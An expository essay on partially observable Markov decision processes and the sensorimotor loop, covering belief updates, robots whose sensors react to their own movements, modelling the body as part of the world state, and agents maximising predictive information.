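# Partially observable Markov decision processes as a model of embodied agents, and the place of the agent's own behaviour

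## The standard model of an agent that senses, computes and acts

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes decisions over time but cannot see the state of the world directly and cannot be sure what its actions will do. At each step the agent receives a noisy observation, computes, and acts. The action changes the world, which then produces the next observation. Operations researchers developed the model for problems such as deciding when to repair a machine. Roboticists now use it to plan for robots, and some biologists use it to describe animals.

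Robots and animals carry their sensors on their bodies. When a robot turns its camera, the image moves even though the room is still. An animal feels and hears its own footsteps. Much of what an embodied agent senses therefore depends on what it is doing at the time, and researchers disagree about where in the model this dependence belongs.

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) starts with a robot that has to find its way around a large office building. The robot has a map, but its wheels and sensors are unreliable. Sometimes it stays put when it should move, or overshoots a turn, and sometimes a corridor looks like a corner. It may be almost sure that it is in the northeast corner of a floor, but not know whether that floor is the fourth or the seventh. A POMDP can represent this kind of uncertainty. A Kalman filter, which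 engineers usually use to track position, cannot, because it represents uncertainty as a single bell-shaped distribution around one best guess.

### The parts of the model

In the definition of Kaelbling and colleagues, a POMDP has six parts:

- S, a finite set of world states;
- A, a finite set of actions;
- T(s, a, s′), the transition function: the probability that the world ends up in state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s;
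- R(s, a), the reward function: the immediate reward the agent can expect from taking action a in state s;
- Ω, a finite set of observations;
- O(s′, a, o), the observation function: the probability of observation o, given that the agent took action a and landed in state s′.

The first four parts alone make a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent sees the state at every step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward, described by T and R, depend only on the present state and action. The decision theorist Ronald Howard compared an MDP to a frog jumping from lily pad to lily pad. *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Monahan, 1982) adds fog over the pond, so the frog is no longer certain which pad it is on, though it can gather some information before it jumps.

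The observation function O takes the action as one of its arguments. In the same stretch of corridor, a robot's camera readings may therefore follow a different distribution after it rolls forward than after it spins on the spot. Monahan's survey already included this dependence, with a matrix of observation probabilities Q(a) for each action, because the decision maker's choices control the observations as well as the hidden process. Some modellers make the observation depend on the state before the move instead of the state after it. According to Kaelbling and colleagues, this adds no expressive power, since one can convert such a model into the standard form by enlarging the set of states.

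The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. For a task with no fixed end, the usual measure is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite and gives early rewards more weight. This expected value also equals the expected total of undiscounted rewards if the run stopped with probability 1 − γ after each step.

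A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. In an MDP it is a table with one action per state. The agent and the world take turns, so there is always a current state to look up. In a POMDP the agent cannot look up the state, and the crudest substitute is a table that maps the latest observation to an action. A robot with such a table does the same thing in every corridor that looks alike. Adding some randomness helps a little because it stops the robot from circling forever, but to behave well the robot needs a memory of what it has done and seen.

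The model has no separate category for actions that gather information. Kaelbling and colleagues regard this as one of its important features, since in general every action both changes the world and reveals something about it. A good policy weighs both effects. For example, a robot that stops to ask the way uses up time, and a robot that drives forward may find out by crashing that it is in a dead end.

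### From a history to a belief

The standard form of memory is the belief state b, a probability distribution that assigns to each world state s the probability b(s) that the world is in s. A complete record of past actions and observations would also serve as a memory, but it grows with every step. Storing only the most probable state takes little space but discards the agent's uncertainty, which can matter for choosing an action. Two robots may have the same best guess about their position, but the one that is lost should perhaps look for a landmark, while the one that is sure should continue its errand.

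Suppose the agent holds belief b, takes action a and receives observation o. Its new belief in a state s′ should be the probability of s′ given all three, and Bayes' rule turns this around:

Pr(s′ | o, a, b) = Pr(o | s′, a, b) · Pr(s′ | a, b) / Pr(o | a, b)

Each term on the right has a simple form. Once the action and the resulting state are fixed, the old belief has no further bearing on the observation, so the first term is just O(s′, a, o). For the second, the agent considers every state s it might have been in, multiplies its belief in s by the chance of getting from s to s′, and adds up the results: Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s). The denominator is the same for every s′ and makes the new beliefs sum to one. The update is therefore

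b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

Kaelbling and colleagues call the component that performs this calculation the state estimator, SE(b, a, o), which takes the old belief, the last action and the new observation as inputs. In the formula's sum, the action shifts probability to wherever the move is likely to have taken the agent, and in O it selects the right description of the sensor.

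A belief that the agent computes in this way is a sufficient statistic, meaning that no further detail about the past would improve its estimate of the present state. The agent can then treat the belief as the state of a new, fully visible MDP and choose actions from it alone. The reward in this MDP is the average of R(s, a) over the states, weighted by b. Kaelbling and colleagues argue that the agent can really expect this reward, and does not earn it merely by believing that it is in a good place, because the belief comes from correct transition and observation functions and so matches the true probabilities. If T or O is wrong, the agent can still apply the same formula, but the resulting belief may not match the world.

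### Four cells in a row

The same article shows a belief changing step by step in a corridor of four cells, numbered from west to east, with a goal in cell 3. The agent observes "goal" in cell 3 and "no goal" in the other three cells. It can move EAST or WEST. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that runs into the end of the corridor stays where it is. At the start the agent is equally likely to be in any cell except the goal. It then moves EAST twice and observes "no goal" both times.

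| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (goal) | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After EAST, before looking | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| After seeing no goal | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| After EAST again, before looking | 0.055 | 0.090 | 0.450 | 0.405 |
| After seeing no goal | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

After the first move, the agent can be in cell 2 only if it started in cell 1 and successfully stepped east, since it was certainly not in cell 3. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.333 = 0.300. The observation "no goal" has probability 1 in cell 2 and 0 in cell 3, so it eliminates the 0.333 probability that the agent moved to cell 3. The remaining probabilities sum to 0.667, and dividing by this sum gives the entry for cell 2, 0.300 / 0.667 = 0.450. After the second move, the agent can be in cell 4 only if it was already there and bumped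 into the wall, which has probability 0.9 × 0.450 = 0.405. The remaining probabilities now sum to 0.55, so the entry for cell 4 is 0.405 / 0.55 = 0.736.

After two failures to find the goal by going east, the agent is fairly confident that it started at the east end. It never becomes certain, because any move may have gone the wrong way. The belief also helps the agent choose its next move. After one move, EAST and WEST each have a 0.45 chance of reaching the goal on the following step. After two moves, WEST has a chance of about 0.68 and EAST about 0.22. An agent with no memory sees the same blank cell both times. If its rule is to go east from blank cells and it starts in cell 4, it reaches the goal only when a move goes the wrong way, which happens one time in ten.

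If the second action is WEST instead and both observations are still "no goal", the same arithmetic gives a final belief of (0.900, 0.018, 0, 0.082). The agent now has a probability of 0.9 of being at the opposite end of the corridor, and the change in belief is due entirely to the change in action. In this example the action affects the belief only through T, because the sensor reading depends on which cell the agent is in and not on how it got there.

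### The sensorimotor loop

Researchers who study embodied agents often draw the cycle differently. In *Organization of the Information Flow in the Perception-Action Loop of Evolved Agents* (2004), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv drew it as a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects and never form a loop. A cycle can be drawn this way by unrolling it in time, with a new copy of every variable at each step. Their variables were the sensor, the actuator, the controller's memory and R, the rest of the environment. The controller uses the current sensor reading and memory to produce an action and a new memory.

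Ay and Zahedi (2014), in *On the Causal Structure of the Sensorimotor Loop*, give the version that later work tends to follow. It has four variables, the world W, the sensor S, the controller C and the actuator A, and four mechanisms. Each mechanism assigns probabilities to its output given its inputs, just as T and O do. (The letters clash with those of the POMDP: a small s in the loop stands for a sensor reading, and w for a world state.)

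- α(w, a; w′) is the world's dynamics: the probability that world state w and action a lead to world state w′.
- β(w; s) is the sensor: the probability of reading s in world state w.
- φ(c, s; c′) is the memory update: the probability that controller state c and reading s lead to controller state c′.
- π(c; a) is the policy: the probability of action a in controller state c.

One pass through the loop applies them in turn. The previous world state and action produce a new world state, the world state produces a reading, the reading and the old controller state produce a new controller state, and that produces an action. The probability of an entire history, after its starting point, is the product of these steps:

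α(wₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁; wₜ) · β(wₜ; sₜ) · φ(cₜ₋₁, sₜ; cₜ) · π(cₜ; aₜ), multiplied over all t

Ay and Zahedi call α and β extrinsic because they express the agent's embodiment, the constraints its body and surroundings place on it. φ and π are intrinsic, and learning can modify them. Removing arrows gives simpler agents. If α does not depend on the action, the agent is a passive observer. If φ does not depend on the reading, the agent runs open-loop. If φ does not depend on the old controller state, the agent is purely reactive, responding only to the current reading.

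*A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2014) describes the sensorimotor loop as a type of POMDP, and most parts of the loop correspond to parts of a POMDP.

| Role | POMDP | Sensorimotor loop |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent cannot see directly | world state s | world state w |
| How the world changes | T(s, a, s′) | α(w, a; w′) |
| How the sensor responds | O(s′, a, o) | β(w; s) |
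| What the agent carries forward | belief b | controller state c |
| How it updates this | SE(b, a, o) | φ(c, s; c′) |
| How it chooses an action | policy, from b | π(c; a) |
| What counts as success | R(s, a) and γ | no counterpart |

The third row is an imperfect match because O takes the action as an argument and β does not. In the loop, an action can affect a reading only by changing the world state, so whether β can describe a sensor that reacts to the agent's movements depends on what the modeller includes in W. Montúfar and colleagues include the body. They treat body and environment together as "the world" because, they argue, the two are entangled parts of a single black box from the controller's side.

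The row for updating has a similar gap, because the state estimator receives the last action and φ does not. No information is lost if the policy is deterministic, since the old controller state already determines the action. But if the policy draws its actions at random, φ does not receive the outcome of the draw and cannot use it to update the controller state. A modeller can fix this by including the draw in the controller state, but the diagram does not require it.

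The POMDP has a reward, which defines the best policy. It also has a fixed rule for memory, since the belief follows from T and O by Bayes' rule. The loop has no reward and no fixed rule for memory. It has an explicit controller, which may be a neural network or a machine with four internal states, and which may remember badly. The controller's states need not be beliefs about anything, and a controller that maintains beliefs is a special case. This suits the study of animals and simple robots, whose controllers can't be assumed to compute a posterior.

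Ay and Zahedi define something close to a belief-based prediction, which they call the agent's world model. It is the probability p(s | c, a) of the next sensor reading given the controller state and the action. Its counterpart in the POMDP is Pr(o | a, b), the denominator of the belief update. The world model depends on the action even though β does not, because the action changes the world before the sensor responds to the world. The agent can estimate the model from its own variables alone, and if every combination of events has nonzero probability, the model stays the same when the agent's policy changes.

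The lack of a reward matters less for measuring what passes around the loop. In *Tracking Information Flow through the Environment*, also from 2004, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv simulated an agent on a grid with a signal source at the centre. The agent moved one cell at a time, and its only sensor indicated which neighbouring cell had the strongest signal. Its controller was a finite-state machine with between 2 and 13 memory states in different runs. The experimenters set the memory to a random value at the start, erased it at step 15, and measured how much information about the original value it held at step 30. Since the erasure cut the internal route, any information recovered must have gone out through the actuators and come back through the sensor. An evolutionary search that scored controllers on this quantity alone found some that stored the value in the agent's position on the grid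 and later recovered it through the signal gradient. The diagram contains no reward function, and the experimenters supplied the goal from outside. The agent's position, which one might think of as a fact about the agent, belongs to R, the rest of the environment.

### Where the two drawings come from

The POMDP grew out of work on controlling random processes with incomplete information. Monahan credits Shiryaev and Dynkin with the first studies of the problem and Drake with the first explicit POMDP. Striebel then proved, for a wide class of control problems, that the belief state (Monahan calls it the information vector) is all the memory a decision maker needs. At about the same time, Aoki and Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, formulated versions for a limited number of steps. Monahan lists applications to machine maintenance,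 quality control, internal auditing and deciding when to stop a search, all far from robotics.

Computing a good policy was harder than defining one, because the number of possible plans grows very quickly with their length. A plan for several steps has to specify a first action, then a continuation for each possible observation, and so on. Even the four-cell corridor, with two actions and two observations, has 2 plans for one step, 8 for two, 128 for three and 32,768 for four. In 1973, Smallwood and Sondik published a way to organise the search in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*. The value of any fixed plan is an average of its values in the separate states, weighted by the belief, so a graph of value against belief is a straight line (or, with more than two states, a flat sheet). The value of acting optimally is the upper edge of all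 these lines. This edge is convex and made of flat pieces, and it tends to sag in the middle, where the agent is unsure of the state, and rise toward the corners, where the agent is sure. An algorithm can discard any plan whose line never touches the upper edge, because at every belief some other plan is better.

Artificial intelligence researchers adopted the model in the 1990s. Planning researchers had mostly worked with deterministic worlds and treated a plan as a sequence of actions. Kaelbling and colleagues, whose article first reached the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1995, set out to bring in the operations researchers' methods, and replaced the sequence with a rule that specifies what to do whatever happens. By the time Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen published *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022), the applications included autonomous driving, grasping,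 target tracking and human-robot interaction, but the definition had hardly changed. Their observation model is still the probability of an observation given the new state and the action, and their belief update is the one derived above. They also caution that the dashed line in the picture, which separates the agent from the system it controls, need not follow the surface of the robot, since the hidden state may include the robot's own joint angles.

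Ay and Löhr (2018), in *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, present the sensorimotor loop as a formal version of an older biological idea, the function-circle of Jakob von Uexküll. An animal picks out certain stimuli from its surroundings and responds to them, and its response changes the surroundings, which alters the stimuli. Uexküll's diagram in *Theoretical Biology* (1926) has receptors and effectors on the outside and two organs inside, a "mark-organ" that arranges incoming impressions and an "action-organ" that arranges outgoing effects. Uexküll thought that this simple circle covered reflexes and instinctive actions, in which the rule governing the animal's action plays no part in what it perceives.

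Uexküll drew a second diagram for the highest animals, which adds a circle inside the central nervous system connecting the action-organ to the mark-organ. Through this circle, the animal perceives the movements of its own limbs along with the signals from outside. According to Uexküll, an animal needs this circle to control its own actions. The circle plays roughly the same role as the action input to the state estimator. The diagrams in Klyubin and colleagues and in Ay and Zahedi have no corresponding arrow from the actuator to the controller.

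## What goes wrong when a robot's sensors react to its own movements

While modelling a robot as a POMDP, a robot builder who blogs as schip666 (2014) found that the robot's own movements set off its sensors. The robot measured the current in its motors to detect when it was stuck, because the current rises when something blocks the wheels, but the current also spiked every time a motor started. An accelerometer meant to detect when someone bumped or lifted the robot also shook whenever the motors started or stopped and whenever the grippers ran. To fix this, the builder had the robot ignore these sensors for a short time after each change of motion.

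schip666 compared the robot to a runner, who pays little attention to the jolt of each footfall because it is expected, but notices at once after running into a telephone pole. The builder concluded that an agent has to know what it is doing to make sense of its sensors. Animals have filters for this purpose, the post adds, but the usual diagram of the sensorimotor loop does not clearly show anything of the kind.

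The current sensor was working correctly. A turning motor generates a voltage, called back electromotive force (back EMF), that opposes the supply and limits the current. Texas Instruments' *DRV8213* (2023), the datasheet for a motor-driver chip, attributes the starting spike to low speed, because the motor has not yet built up much back EMF. In a stall, the back EMF falls to zero, so the current also rises. The motor is barely turning in both cases, so a more accurate current sensor would not help to tell them apart.

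The chip handles the spike much as the builder did, using a timer to ignore high current just after the motor starts. In the datasheet's example, the spike lasts 100 milliseconds, and the timer has to run for at least 120 milliseconds to allow for imprecise components. If the motor is jammed from the start, the chip cannot report the jam until the timer runs out.

Texas Instruments also describes a simpler method, in which a microcontroller reports a stall only if the current stays high for longer than a starting spike would. This method uses a short memory of past readings and doesn't need the start command. The builder's conclusion is therefore slightly too strong, because a robot can sometimes manage without knowing its own actions if it has time to wait. But it has to wait at every stall, even during steady running, when a robot that knew it hadn't just started the motor could treat a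 high reading as good evidence immediately.

Ignoring a sensor works when the disturbance is short and infrequent, but a runner's feet keep hitting the ground, and the runner still has to notice the pole. Legged robots that patrol buildings have the same problem with sound. *Open-Set Ego-Noise Separation for Legged-Robot Audition* (Shoda, Louhi Kasahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose microphones are meant to pick up events such as screams and sirens, but also pick up footsteps, rattling joints and motor noise. If the microphones switched off at each step, the robot would miss sounds for much of its patrol. Nor can the robot subtract the noise just by knowing when a foot lands, because the sound also depends on the floor. Shoda and colleagues instead train a program on recordings of the robot's own walks to remove its noise and keep other sounds.

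Another common remedy is to raise the threshold until the robot's own movement no longer triggers the alarm. In *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025), for example, a robot registers a contact only if the estimated force is more than twice the largest value from a contact-free run. But light contacts may then fall below the threshold.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CoPRE*, measured how serious this can be. They had robot arms push stacks of books and tried to detect the contact from torque estimates based on motor signals. One detector compared each estimate with a learned prediction of the torque in free movement. When they set its threshold using contact-free repeats of the same push, it detected every contact with the heaviest stack and 22% of those with the lightest. To avoid false alarms on a recording of more varied free movement as well, they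 needed a threshold about two and a half times as high, and the detector then missed all 45 pushes. Their own detector still detected 74%. It predicts the torque from the arm's commands and earlier readings, leaves out the latest readings because a contact may already have affected them, and gives less weight to joints whose torque is hard to predict.

### Three effects of an action on the next reading

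An action can affect what the agent senses next in three ways:

- It can change the world. A robot pushes a block, and its camera then shows the block in a new place.
- It can change the reading while everything outside the robot stays the same. A motor starts on a clear floor, and the current spikes.
- It can select what the robot senses. The robot turns its camera from the door to the window.

The trouble in the blog post comes from changes in the sensor reading that the robot itself causes. Moving a block changes the surroundings, which the transition function T describes. Starting a motor or turning a camera leaves the surroundings as they were, and the POMDP's observation function O(s′, a, o) can describe the effect of either on the reading. But an image of the window after the camera turns is still good evidence about the room, though about a different part of it, while a high current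 when the motor starts is evidence of almost nothing except the start.

Research on active perception is mostly about choosing what to sense. *Revisiting Active Perception* (2016) defines an active perceiver as an agent that knows why it wishes to sense, then chooses what to perceive and determines how, when and where to do so. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) apply a similar test in *Active Visual Perception*. A robot following a route keeps receiving new images, but its sensing is active only if it chose the movement partly for the evidence it expected to get. By contrast, a motor's current spikes whenever the motor starts, whatever the reason for starting it.

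One movement can have several of these effects. Tummala and Hartmann (2026), in *Active sensing as control over sensory acquisition*, point out that an agent that moves a sensor to learn more also has to keep track of the sensor's position. It has to separate input caused by its own movement (reafference) from input with an outside cause (exafference). A bat's call produces a useful echo, but the bat has to detect that echo despite its own calls. An agent can also choose an action to avoid disturbing its sensors. Tummala and Hartmann give the example of a listener who keeps still to make less noise. A robot could stop its motors before listening, though this would take time.

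### What a high reading is worth

An invented example shows how much the robot loses if it ignores its action. Suppose its motor is stalled in 2% of time steps, both when the robot has just tried to start it and when the robot has had it running for a while. One time step in ten is a start. A stalled motor gives a high current reading with probability 0.95. A free motor gives one with probability 0.90 at a start and 0.02 in steady running.

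A robot that takes no account of its action can only use the average for a free motor, which is 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.108. Bayes' rule then gives

Pr(stall | high) = (0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.108) ≈ 0.15

If the robot knows its action, it can replace 0.108 with the figure for that action.

| What the robot knows about its action | Chance of a high reading from a free motor | Chance of a stall after a high reading |
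|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.108 | 15% |
| It has just started the motor | 0.90 | 2% |
| The motor was already running | 0.02 | 49% |

The 15% is correct as an average over all high readings, about 72% of which come at starts. But the blind estimate is seven times too high at a start, and less than a third of what it should be in steady running. Adjusting the alarm level does not help. If the robot stops whenever the estimate exceeds 10%, it will stop at about nine starts in ten, and if the level is raised to 30%, no single high reading will make it stop.

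The builder's remedy worked because a high reading at a start is very weak evidence of a stall. It is only 1.06 times as likely from a stalled motor as from a free one, compared with 47.5 times (0.95 / 0.02) in steady running. Ignoring the reading at a start leaves the probability of a stall at 2.0%, and using it correctly raises that only to 2.1%. If a free motor gave a high reading at only 30% of starts, the correct probability would be 6%, and ignoring the reading would discard useful evidence.

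The error can grow over several steps. Suppose the starting spike lasts for three readings, and a motor that is stalled at the first is still stalled at the third. A robot that uses the average figure of 0.108 each time, and treats the readings as independent evidence, becomes 93% sure of a stall, because it counts the effects of a single start as three separate coincidences. With the correct figure for a start, it would stay at about 2%.

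### Where the action drops out of the loop

schip666 had seen a diagram of the loop in a talk by Daniel Polani. An online search for it turned up a pair of drawings that Keyan Zahedi had made for Nihat Ay's research group. The right-hand drawing was the causal diagram, with world, sensor, controller and actuator unrolled in time. The builder thought at first that the theorists had oversimplified, but then noticed that the left-hand drawing, a schematic of the same loop, had an arrow between the actuators and the sensors with the label "Internal stimulation". The causal diagram has no such arrow. When the builder asked about this, Ay replied that the group counts the agent's body as part of the world.

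Pfeifer, Lungarella and Iida (2007) had already illustrated the link in *Self-Organization, Embodiment, and Biologically Inspired Robotics*, with a drawing in which forces, torques and accelerations inside the body reach the sensors together with stimuli from outside. According to the caption, the resulting patterns depend on the motor commands.

Ay and Zahedi's mechanisms leave out the action in two places. One is the sensor, β(w; s), which gives the probability of a reading from the world state alone. If w includes the fact that the motor has just started, β can assign a high reading the right probability. If w covers only the robot's surroundings, β has to use the average of 0.108, which depends on how often the robot starts its motor. If the robot began to start its motor in half of all steps instead of a tenth, the average would rise to 0.46, and the chance of a stall after a high reading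 would be 4%. But β is supposed to describe the constraints of the body and its surroundings, which should not change just because the robot adopts a new policy.

The sensor determines what the world state w must include. In *Interactive Diffusion Policy* (2026), proximity sensors on a robot arm can register the arm's own links as an approaching object. The correction depends on the current joint angles, so w needs to include the arm's posture but not the last command. For the motor current, posture is not enough. The world state in Zahedi and Ay's *Quantifying Morphological Computation* (2013) covers both cases because it includes everything physical. In their scheme, S and A are only signals, such as camera pixels or the number a program sends to a motor controller, while the camera and motor belong to W.

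The memory update, φ(c, s; c′), also omits the action, but this matters only when the policy chooses at random. Suppose that in a certain controller state the policy restarts the motor with probability 0.1 and otherwise keeps it running. After a high reading, the controller has the same information in either case, so it can do no better than the blind estimate of 15%, even if the world state is complete and β is exactly right.

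In the POMDP of Kaelbling and colleagues, both the observation function and the state estimator take the action as an input. Other work on POMDPs sometimes omits the action from one of the two. In *Hierarchical POMDP Controller Optimization by Likelihood Maximization* (2012), the agent's memory is a finite set of nodes. The agent chooses an action at random at each node, and the next node depends on the old node and the observation but not on the action. In *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (2017), the memory update takes the action as an input, but the observation depends only on the state, which the paper acknowledges is a special case.

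| Model | Action affects the reading directly | Action enters the memory update |
|---|---|---|
| Kaelbling and colleagues | yes | yes |
| *Hierarchical POMDP Controller Optimization by Likelihood Maximization* | yes | no |
| *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* | no | yes |
| Ay and Zahedi | no | no |

A "no" in the last column is not always a fault. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026), the memory update also leaves out the action, but each node has a single fixed action, so the node already identifies it. If actions are random, the modeller has to give the controller the outcome of the random choice, either directly or through a sensor that registers what the motors are doing. A better description of the world does not provide this information by itself.

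## The view that the body belongs to the world state

If Ay's group is right to count the agent's body as part of the world, the builder should have included the body in the world state, and the diagram does not need to change.

Zahedi, Ay and Der (2009) had already adopted this convention in *Higher coordination with less control*. They also deliberately left out any arrow from the actuator to the controller's memory. In their scheme every input to the controller comes from a sensor, so the controller can get information about what its motors are doing only through sensors.

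The convention leaves the controller with one input channel and one output channel. According to Montúfar and colleagues, the world can affect the brain only through what the sensors report, and the brain can affect the world only through what it sends to the actuators. A direct arrow from actuator to sensor would add a route that bypasses the world. *Quantifying Morphological Computation based on an Information Decomposition of the Sensorimotor Loop* (2015) compares the boundary around the controller to one used in reinforcement learning, where the environment is whatever the agent cannot control arbitrarily. A controller can choose which number to send to a motor, but load and inertia also affect how fast the motor turns, so by this test the motor is part of the environment.

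Users of POMDPs have long included facts about the agent itself in the state, without stating this as a principle. In the four-cell corridor, the hidden state is the agent's own position. In Tag, a test problem that Lauri and colleagues describe, a robot has to find and catch a moving opponent, and the state contains both positions. Lauri and colleagues add that a robot may be uncertain about both its internal condition and its surroundings, and that a single belief can cover both.

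### Moving the last action into the state

Anyone who wants the sensor to depend on the state alone can always have it. Take a POMDP with the standard observation function O(s′, a, o), and build a second model whose states are pairs (s, k), where s is a state of the original model and k is the action the agent took last. The actions and observations stay the same. The other parts become:

- T⁺((s, k), a, (s′, k′)) = T(s, a, s′) if k′ = a, and 0 otherwise;
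- O⁺((s′, k′), o) = O(s′, k′, o);
- R⁺((s, k), a) = R(s, a).

The new observation function O⁺ has only the state and the observation as arguments, just like the sensor β in the sensorimotor loop.

The two models are equivalent. If the agent takes action a in state s, the probability in the original model of landing in s′ and observing o is T(s, a, s′) · O(s′, a, o). In the new model the agent can only land in a pair whose second entry is a, so the probability of landing in (s′, a) and observing o is T(s, a, s′) · O⁺((s′, a), o), which is the same number. The probability of a whole run is a product of such steps, so for any sequence of actions, each sequence of states and observations is equally likely in both models and earns the same rewards. An agent can base its choices only on its past actions and observations, so every policy has the same expected reward in both models, and the same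 policies are best in both. There is no last action at the start, but the modeller can put any action in the second slot because T⁺ and R⁺ ignore it.

The new model has up to |S| × |A| states. The conversion resembles the one Kaelbling and colleagues mention for observations that depend on the previous state, but it stores the last action rather than the previous state.

In the stall example, the motor's original states are "free" and "stalled" and the actions are "start" and "keep running", so the new model has four states. In each state, the sensor has a fixed probability of a high reading however often the robot starts its motor, so the model no longer uses an average that shifts with the robot's policy.

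Storing only the last action is not always enough. If the starting spike lasts for three readings, the state has to include the last three actions, which gives up to |S| × |A|³ states, or 16 for the motor. Motor speed could replace those actions with a single variable, since low speed causes the spike. A physical variable also stays correct when a command fails. If a loose wire keeps the motor from starting, the last action is still "start", but there is no spike. The view is therefore strongest when the world state describes the body's physical condition and omits the history of commands.

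### Which facts about the body matter

Once the body is part of the world, a world state could include every screw in the agent's body. Ay and Löhr give a criterion for which differences between world states matter to the agent. Suppose the agent carries out a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what it senses. Each starting state then gives a probability distribution over the sensor readings that follow. If two states give the same distribution for every possible sequence of actions, the agent cannot tell them apart by any experiment, and Ay and Löhr put them in the same class. The resulting classes keep exactly the distinctions that the agent's sensors and actions can reveal. They are Ay and Löhr's formal version of Uexküll's *Umwelt*, the world as it exists for a particular animal.

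The criterion treats facts about the body and facts about the room alike. In the motor example, a stalled motor gives a high reading with the same probability whether or not the robot has just tried to start it, and what happens next depends only on the stall and the next action. The two stalled states therefore belong to the same class, so the robot's *Umwelt* has three classes, although the conversion produced four states. The *Umwelt* also omits a scratch on the casing that never affects a reading.

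An outside observer may need finer distinctions than the agent does. Ay and Löhr show this with a five-state world and an agent that only watches, through a sensor that reads 0 or 1. In states 1, 4 and 5 the two readings are equally likely, in state 2 the reading is always 0, and in state 3 it is always 1. State 1 leads to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability, and both lead to state 4. States 4 and 5 never change. An agent that starts in state 1 receives a series of fair coin flips. The first reading is random because the sensor is random in state 1, the second because the world has moved at random to state 2 or 3, and the rest because the sensor is random in state 4. An agent that starts in state 4 or 5 also receives fair coin flips. The agent can therefore never tell these three starting states apart, although an observer who knows the dynamics can see that state 1 has a different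 future.

Ay and Löhr prove that the agent loses nothing by ignoring the difference. Under mathematical conditions that any world with finitely many states meets, there is an alternative account of the world's dynamics that uses only the agent's own classes and perfectly predicts the agent's readings, whatever the agent does. In the example, the agent could suppose that state 1 leads straight to state 4.

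This supports the idea that the body needs no separate place in the model. But the definition compares readings under a given sequence of actions, so an agent can use these distinctions only if it knows which actions it has taken. The theory does not count that knowledge as part of the *Umwelt*. Ay and Löhr conclude that a "blind actor", which acts but has no sensors, has no *Umwelt*, because only an outside observer could distinguish the effects of its actions.

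### Why a direct arrow might make an agent dream

Ay's reply to schip666 also gives a reason for keeping a direct arrow out of the diagram. Ay wrote that an agent that learns by maximising an information measure "starts to dream" if it has an internal link from its actuators to its sensors. It then maximises the measure by decoupling from its environment.

The measure Ay had in mind was predictive information, which is how much the past of the sensor stream tells about its future. No robot can sample its whole past and future, so Ay's group uses a one-step version. With S for the present reading and S′ for the next one, it is

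I(S′; S) = H(S′) − H(S′ | S)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 0 when the outcome is certain and 2 when four outcomes are equally likely. H(S′) is high if the agent meets many different readings equally often. H(S′ | S) is the uncertainty about the next reading once the present one is known. To score well, an agent has to make its input both varied and predictable. A sensor that always gives the same reading scores 0 because H(S′) is 0, and one that gives random readings scores 0 because the present reading does not help to predict the next.

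Suppose the sensor has four states and a direct link lets the agent set the next one. The agent can cycle through them: 1, 2, 3, 4, 1 and so on. All four readings are equally common, so H(S′) = 2 bits. Each reading determines the next, so H(S′ | S) = 0. The score is therefore 2 bits, the highest possible with four states.

Now let the command go out through a world that follows the cycle 80% of the time and otherwise slips to one of the other three states at random. The readings are still equally common, but the remaining uncertainty is

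H(S′ | S) = −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ (0.2 / 3) ≈ 1.04

The same cycle now scores only about 0.96 bits. An agent with both routes available would learn to use the direct link and ignore the world. This preference comes entirely from the second term, because H(S′) is 2 bits on either route. An agent that maximised variety alone would have no reason to prefer the direct link.

The conversion above weakens this argument. If the world state stores the last action of the agent with the direct link, the diagram no longer has an arrow from actuator to sensor, but each sequence of readings has the same probability as before, and the cycle still scores 2 bits. Redrawing the diagram therefore cannot stop an agent from dreaming. A real body could, because its friction and inertia keep the agent from setting its readings at will. Ay's solution has to be a rule about how to build the robot as well as how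 to draw the diagram.

*Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors* (Martius, Der and Ay, 2013), a paper from the same group, starts with the example of a single neuron whose sensor reads the neuron's own last action plus some noise. This fits the diagram, although the "world" only returns the neuron's action to it. When the neuron adjusts itself to increase a version of predictive information, it settles into switching back and forth between two states that it creates itself.

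### Robots that maximise predictive information

In the experiments of Zahedi, Ay and Der, simulated two-wheeled robots, each 10 cm across, moved about an empty arena of eight by eight metres. Each robot was either alone or hinged to others in a chain of three or five. The only sensors measured the wheels' actual speeds, and the only actions were the target speeds set by the controllers. The experimenters sorted both into four bins, fast and slow in each direction. In some runs each robot had one controller for both wheels, and in others each wheel had its own. The controllers could not communicate. Each run lasted a million steps, about 28 simulated hours, while the controllers adjusted their policies to increase one-step predictive information.

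| Robots in the chain | One controller per wheel (maximum 2 bits) | One controller per robot (maximum 4 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.66 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

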